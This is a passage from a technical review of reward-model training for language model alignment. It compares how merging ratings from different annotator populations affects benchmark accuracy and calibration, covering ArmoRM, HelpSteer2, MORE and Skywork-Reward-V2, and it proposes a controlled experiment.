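and raising $\lambda$ whenever average safety is too low. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight, but one that adapts to the safety head's unit. If the safety scores and the floor were both halved, the $\lambda$ needed to hold safety at the floor would double.

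After lowering the length reward's weight failed, Liu and colleagues used a simpler condition. Their model earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on a hard competition benchmark rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before any of this training, 85.6% of answers were too long. With the condition in place, lowering the length reward's weight also gradually made answers longer, as expected.

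In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues replace the single score with a set of reward functions, each with a share of the vote. They fit the set so that if 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, functions with about 70% of the vote should prefer it too. The developer then trains a separate chat model on each function, and can show users several answers, let them pick a model, or draw a model at random according to the shares. The vote uses only each function's ranking of the responses, so the functions need no common unit or zero point.

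Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of functions is enough for a good match. The number needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared gap between the functions' votes and the annotators'. Finding a set that matches perfectly is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so in practice they add one function at a time, each trained on the remaining mismatch. The method doesn't require knowing who the annotators are, but it can't recover the groups behind the votes, because many different populations would produce the same percentages. A developer therefore couldn't label one function "experts" and another "crowdworkers". Each function still gives a response only one score, which combines helpfulness and safety in a fixed trade-off that nobody can read from the function.

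## What experiments show about mixing sources

Developers merge sources hoping for a better reward model. Testing whether merging helps requires changing where the ratings come from and keeping everything else the same, but published comparisons nearly always change several things at once.

### ArmoRM and its backbone

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared ArmoRM with FsfairX, the single-score Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench and FsfairX scored 83.6.

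| RewardBench category | FsfairX | ArmoRM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | −2.5 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | +11.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | +4.4 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | +10.9 |
| Prior Sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 | −0.6 |

Wang and colleagues credit ArmoRM's design and gate for its performance, but the model also had the attribute ratings, the gate's extra choices and the verbosity correction. They didn't test it with each of these removed in turn, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

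The gain in Reasoning may have little to do with attributes. The gate's training data included many pairs about mathematics and code, the subjects that Reasoning covers. Another 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in the same comparison, which compares two responses side by side and has no attribute heads, scored 94.7 on Reasoning. It scored only 65.8 on Chat Hard, though, so ArmoRM's gain there is harder to explain without attributes. The verbosity correction could account for some of that gain if the worse response in those pairs is often the longer one.

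### Models trained on one population

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released the HelpSteer2 reward models at about the same time, trained on ratings from a single population. They leave Prior Sets out of the RewardBench average, which raises ArmoRM's score to 90.8 and FsfairX's to 84.7. On that average, their reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 88.8, and the one built on NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter model scored 92.0.

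Training on about 10,000 pairs from one population worked roughly as well as training on more than half a million examples from eight datasets. But NVIDIA's models were 9 and 42 times the size of ArmoRM, and a larger model can make up for a lot of missing data. NVIDIA also chose its weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence because they best separated the good and bad responses in RewardBench. If it used those weights for the benchmark scores too, the scores are slightly inflated.

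A more useful result in the same paper holds the model fixed. Wang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four datasets, one at a time:

| Training data | RewardBench without Prior Sets |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 |

The gap between the best and worst dataset is 22.7 points, almost four times the gap between ArmoRM and FsfairX, though the datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their raters. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 are at opposite ends of the table, even though they share attributes, a scale and a contractor. A developer who compared a merged model with one trained on HelpSteer alone would probably conclude that merging helps a great deal, and might conclude the opposite after comparing it with one trained on HelpSteer2. A merged model should therefore be compared with the best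 single source, not an average one.

### Different heads on the same merged ratings

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the ratings in ArmoRM's merged corpus: ArmoRM's linear heads, Dorka's quantile heads and their own diffusion model. They used newer benchmarks. PPE has one part based on people's choices and another based on known answers. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. RM-Bench tests whether a model detects small errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench has pairs in which one response is objectively correct.

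| Benchmark | ArmoRM | Quantile heads | Diffusion model | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench v2 | 66.5 | 70.7 | 65.6 | 62.9 |
| PPE, people's choices | 60.6 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 63.1 |
| PPE, known answers | 61.4 | 60.3 | 63.8 | 61.1 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 61.1 | 78.0 | 70.2 |
| RM-Bench | 67.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| JudgeBench | 53.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Average | 62.3 | 64.1 | 66.2 | 64.3 |

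Wang and colleagues say that the data and backbone are the same and only the head differs. That is roughly right for ArmoRM and the diffusion model, although ArmoRM's total score also depends on a gate trained on a million preference choices. It looks wrong for the quantile model, which, judging by its name, uses Llama 3.1, while FsfairX uses Llama 3.

The diffusion model's lead over ArmoRM is also less solid than it looks from the averages. More than half of it comes from one benchmark, RMB. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had also reported a higher JudgeBench score for ArmoRM, 59.7 rather than the 53.2 used in this comparison. With that paper's ArmoRM scores on all six benchmarks, ArmoRM averages 63.5 and the lead falls from 3.9 points to 2.7.

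Even a perfectly matched version of this comparison would test only the heads, because all three models learned from the same mixture of sources. The last column is more relevant to merging because FsfairX was trained without attribute ratings. It beats ArmoRM on average, whichever ArmoRM figures one uses. ArmoRM still has the advantage it showed in 2024 on RewardBench v2, but mostly not elsewhere.

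The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues trained a chat model against each reward model, with the same starting point and prompts. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the chat model scored 59.4 before training, 71.5 after training with ArmoRM, 73.6 with FsfairX (ArmoRM's backbone) and 74.8 with the diffusion model. The differences among the three reward models are small, but they provide no evidence that merging attributes made ArmoRM more useful for training than its backbone.

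Wang and colleagues also trained the diffusion model, with a single output, on 273,000 pairwise choices from another collection. It averaged 65.8 on the six benchmarks. A version trained on half of the merged corpus, 284,000 examples, averaged 65.1. The full corpus gave 66.2, or 65.9 averaged over ten random seeds. Training on 19 attributes from eight datasets therefore gave no clear improvement over training on one choice per pair. The prompts differ between the two collections, though, so this isn't a clean test of labels either.

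### Mixing five preference datasets

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, come closer to isolating the effect of mixing. For each base model, they trained one reward model on each of five human preference datasets and another on all five together. All were ordinary Bradley-Terry models that give each response a single score. The datasets were Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, Open Assistant, comparisons of answers from WebGPT (a model that searches the web), and comparisons of summaries.

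The table compares the mixed model with the single-source models, each tested on its own dataset. The accuracies are averages calculated from the paper's five per-dataset figures, and they don't always match the averages printed there.

| Base model | Accuracy, single source | Accuracy, mixed | Calibration error, single source | Calibration error, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 65.5% | 62.6% | 0.036 | 0.054 |
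| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 65.4% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 69.4% | 70.1% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

Mixing sources lowered overall accuracy somewhat for the small models but not for the large ones. The large models' result slightly overstates the benefit of mixing, because the mixed model trained on about five times as many pairs as each single-source model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on WebGPT, the smallest dataset, and fell by 1.0 on helpfulness and 2.1 on harmlessness. Extra data would help most on the smallest dataset, whichever population of annotators supplied it.

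Calibration got worse at every size. *Expected calibration error* measures how far a model's predicted win probabilities are from the truth. Zeng and colleagues sort the predictions into ten bins by confidence and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If a model is 80% confident on average in one bin and right 72% of the time, that bin has a gap of 0.08.

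Different scale parameters would produce this pattern. In the earlier example, experts pick the better response 88% of the time and crowdworkers 62% of the time, for the same true difference. A model trained on equal numbers of their choices, and unable to tell from the text who made them, would predict 75%. It would still favor the better response, but its prediction would be 13 points too low for experts and 13 points too high for crowdworkers. Zeng and colleagues' explanation is that training exaggerates the gaps between rewards. They didn't estimate scale parameters, so the cause is still uncertain.

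Their remedy, called MORE, reweights the datasets in every training batch. If $g_i$ is the slope of the loss on dataset $i$ with respect to the head's weights, MORE chooses non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 and minimize

$$\Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i\Big\|^2.$$

Suppose two datasets produce gradients on the reward model's head that are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3. The weighted sum of these gradients is shortest when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the dataset with the larger gradient gets the smaller weight. With the 7-billion-parameter model, MORE reduced the calibration error from 0.057 to 0.046 and left accuracy about the same (70.3%). The single-source models still had a lower calibration error, 0.033.

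Zeng and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of four responses for further training of a chat model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the chat model trained with MORE won 45% of the time and the one trained with plain mixing won 32%; the rest were ties. They take this as evidence that calibration matters for alignment, but that inference is doubtful. Rescaling all the rewards changes the calibration error but not which of the four responses scores highest, so MORE's choices must have differed for some other reason.

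Zeng and colleagues averaged the rewards from the five single-source models without first putting them on a common scale. Accuracy fell to 58.2% with the 7-billion-parameter base and to 53.4% with the larger one, barely better than guessing. They attribute the drop to conflicting preferences. But the rewards also had very different spreads, and a model trained only on summaries may score a chat response more or less at random. They could easily have checked how much of the drop came from the differences in scale by standardizing the rewards before averaging.

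### Training on choices and ratings together

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports large gains from joint training. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, attribute heads trained on HelpSteer2 alone scored 66.0 on RewardBench. Adding 40,000 choices from a separate collection and training on both datasets together raised the score to 79.9. For a 2-billion-parameter model trained on those choices, adding HelpSteer2's ratings raised the score from 64.2 to 71.0.

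In both cases the joint model had more data as well as a second source. A smaller experiment in the appendix removes that difference. There the choices came from the same dataset as the ratings, by adding up each response's attribute scores and calling the higher total the winner. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the attribute heads still improved by 5 to 6 points, on both HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. No new rater was involved, so part of the benefit comes from having two losses and not from having two sources. (Even the improved heads scored only about 56, where guessing gives 50.)

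An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate like ArmoRM's, trained on 80,000 choices and 20,000 HelpSteer2 ratings, scored 90.4 on RewardBench. It matched ArmoRM's score in the same table with about a thirtieth of the rated examples. The base models differ, but eight rating datasets are evidently not necessary to reach that score.

### A large mixture with a single score

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which have no attribute heads, achieved the strongest results in this group. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million response pairs from public datasets and trained the models on 26 million of them, using only the Bradley-Terry loss.

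People and language models did different parts of the labelling. Human annotators followed a strict protocol and could use search engines and other tools, as long as they made the final judgement. Their labels exposed the reward model's weak spots and served as worked examples for the language models, which labelled many more pairs. A later stage automatically kept or relabelled the remaining millions of pairs, with reward models as a check.

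Liu and colleagues write that scoring each response separately had worked better elsewhere. They used choices between responses anyway, because they thought it impractical to hold people and language models to a shared standard. This avoids the problem of matching rating scales, since no ratings are collected.

Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averages 76.9 on the six newer benchmarks, more than ten points above the diffusion model. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter version beats ArmoRM on their seven-benchmark average, by 70.9 to 67.4. Mixed labelling is therefore compatible with a very good single score, but these results don't show that the mixing helped, because the models also had newer backbones, far more data and much more careful filtering.

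They also looked at 31 open reward models and found that an increase in RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't reliably come with better scores on newer benchmarks. ArmoRM's original gain was within that range.

### What pairwise accuracy can't test

All of these benchmarks test whether a reward model gives the better response a higher total score, not whether the honesty head measures honesty.

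Take a model that adds two heads with equal weights, and suppose response A is the better one.

| | A: correctness, clarity | B: correctness, clarity | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads match their names | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.50 | 1.2 and 0.9 |
| Heads have swapped attributes | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.40 | 1.2 and 0.9 |
| Both heads copy an overall impression | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.45 | 1.2 and 0.9 |

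A wins by 0.3 every time, so a benchmark can't distinguish a model whose heads are right from one whose heads are mislabelled or redundant. In general, if $v_i$ is the list of weights inside linear head $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight on its score, then

$$R=\sum_i w_i\,v_i^{\top}f=\Big(\sum_i w_i v_i\Big)^{\top}f.$$

Only the sum in brackets affects the result, and infinitely many sets of heads have the same sum. A gate that changes the weights from prompt to prompt rules out some of these sets, but swapping the names of any two heads would still leave every benchmark score unchanged.

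This changes how to read the jump from 66.0 to 79.9 in joint training. The test used the plain average of HelpSteer2's five heads, including verbosity and complexity. The score would rise if the correctness head became better at judging correctness, but also if leakage shifted all five heads towards predicting which response people prefer.

RMB reports helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but it does this by sorting the prompts into two groups and using the same total score for both, so it doesn't test the individual heads. Wang and colleagues ran one of the rare tests of individual heads against people's ratings of the same attribute, comparing the diffusion model with repeated HelpSteer2 ratings for helpfulness and correctness. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) makes the related criticism that a focus on pairwise judgements may lead developers to ignore the benefits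 of continuous scores.

### The missing experiment

A clean test would use one set of responses to prompts of every kind the finished model will face. Crowdworkers, experts and a language model would each rate every response on every attribute, using the same rubric and scale. Two ratings from each source would let the developer separate noise from real disagreement.

The developer would then train several reward models with the same backbone, loss and number of ratings:

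- one for each population, using only its ratings;
- one in which each rating comes from a population picked at random;
- the same again, after anchor items have put the ratings on a common scale;
- one in which each attribute has its own population, for instance experts for correctness and crowdworkers for helpfulness.

Developers who merge sources often end up with the last of these. The developer would judge each model one attribute at a time, comparing each head's predictions on new responses with each population's ratings. If random mixing made the predictions worse and calibration fixed them, the populations were using the rating scales differently. If calibration didn't fix them, the populations probably order the responses differently. For the last model, the developer would also check whether its heads correlate with one another about as strongly as averaged ratings do, since a merged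 vector could predict every attribute well and still get those correlations wrong.

Collecting this data is feasible. If three populations each rate 10,000 responses twice on five attributes, they produce 300,000 ratings, of which 200,000 come from people. That is fewer than the roughly 320,000 human ratings behind HelpSteer2's published scores. With 2,000 responses held back for testing, a correlation of 0.70 between a head's scores and a population's ratings would have a standard error of about 0.011, small enough to detect any difference that matters.

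No published study seems to have built one reward model from attributes rated by different groups, but two have tested parts of the idea. *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) describes training a small language model on the same product reviews five times, each time with labels from a different source: experts, two annotation vendors, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The task was to find what people used a product for. The experts found a use in about 30% of the reviews, and the vendors in 24% and 18%. The models trained on the vendors' labels also found fewer uses, and did significantly worse than the others. Because the reviews were identical, the labels must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that a trained model reproduces its annotators' habits. The study didn't mix labels from different sources, though, and the models weren't reward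 models.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models on human choices and a language model's choices over the same response pairs, where the two kinds of label agree 68% of the time. It aims to weight the sources so that the trained model suits a particular target, such as science and coding choices from HelpSteer3. Each model gives a single score, so the experiment can't show how mixing sources affects separate attributes.

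Existing data would allow a rough version of the full test. MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts judged helpfulness and harmlessness as well as overall preference, and a language model could cheaply add the third population. Because the labels are choices, this would test scale parameters but not rating scales. Helpfulness would be the more informative attribute, because annotators took opposite sides on 43% of pairs. They agreed completely on harmlessness 87% of the time, so changing the population could make little difference there.
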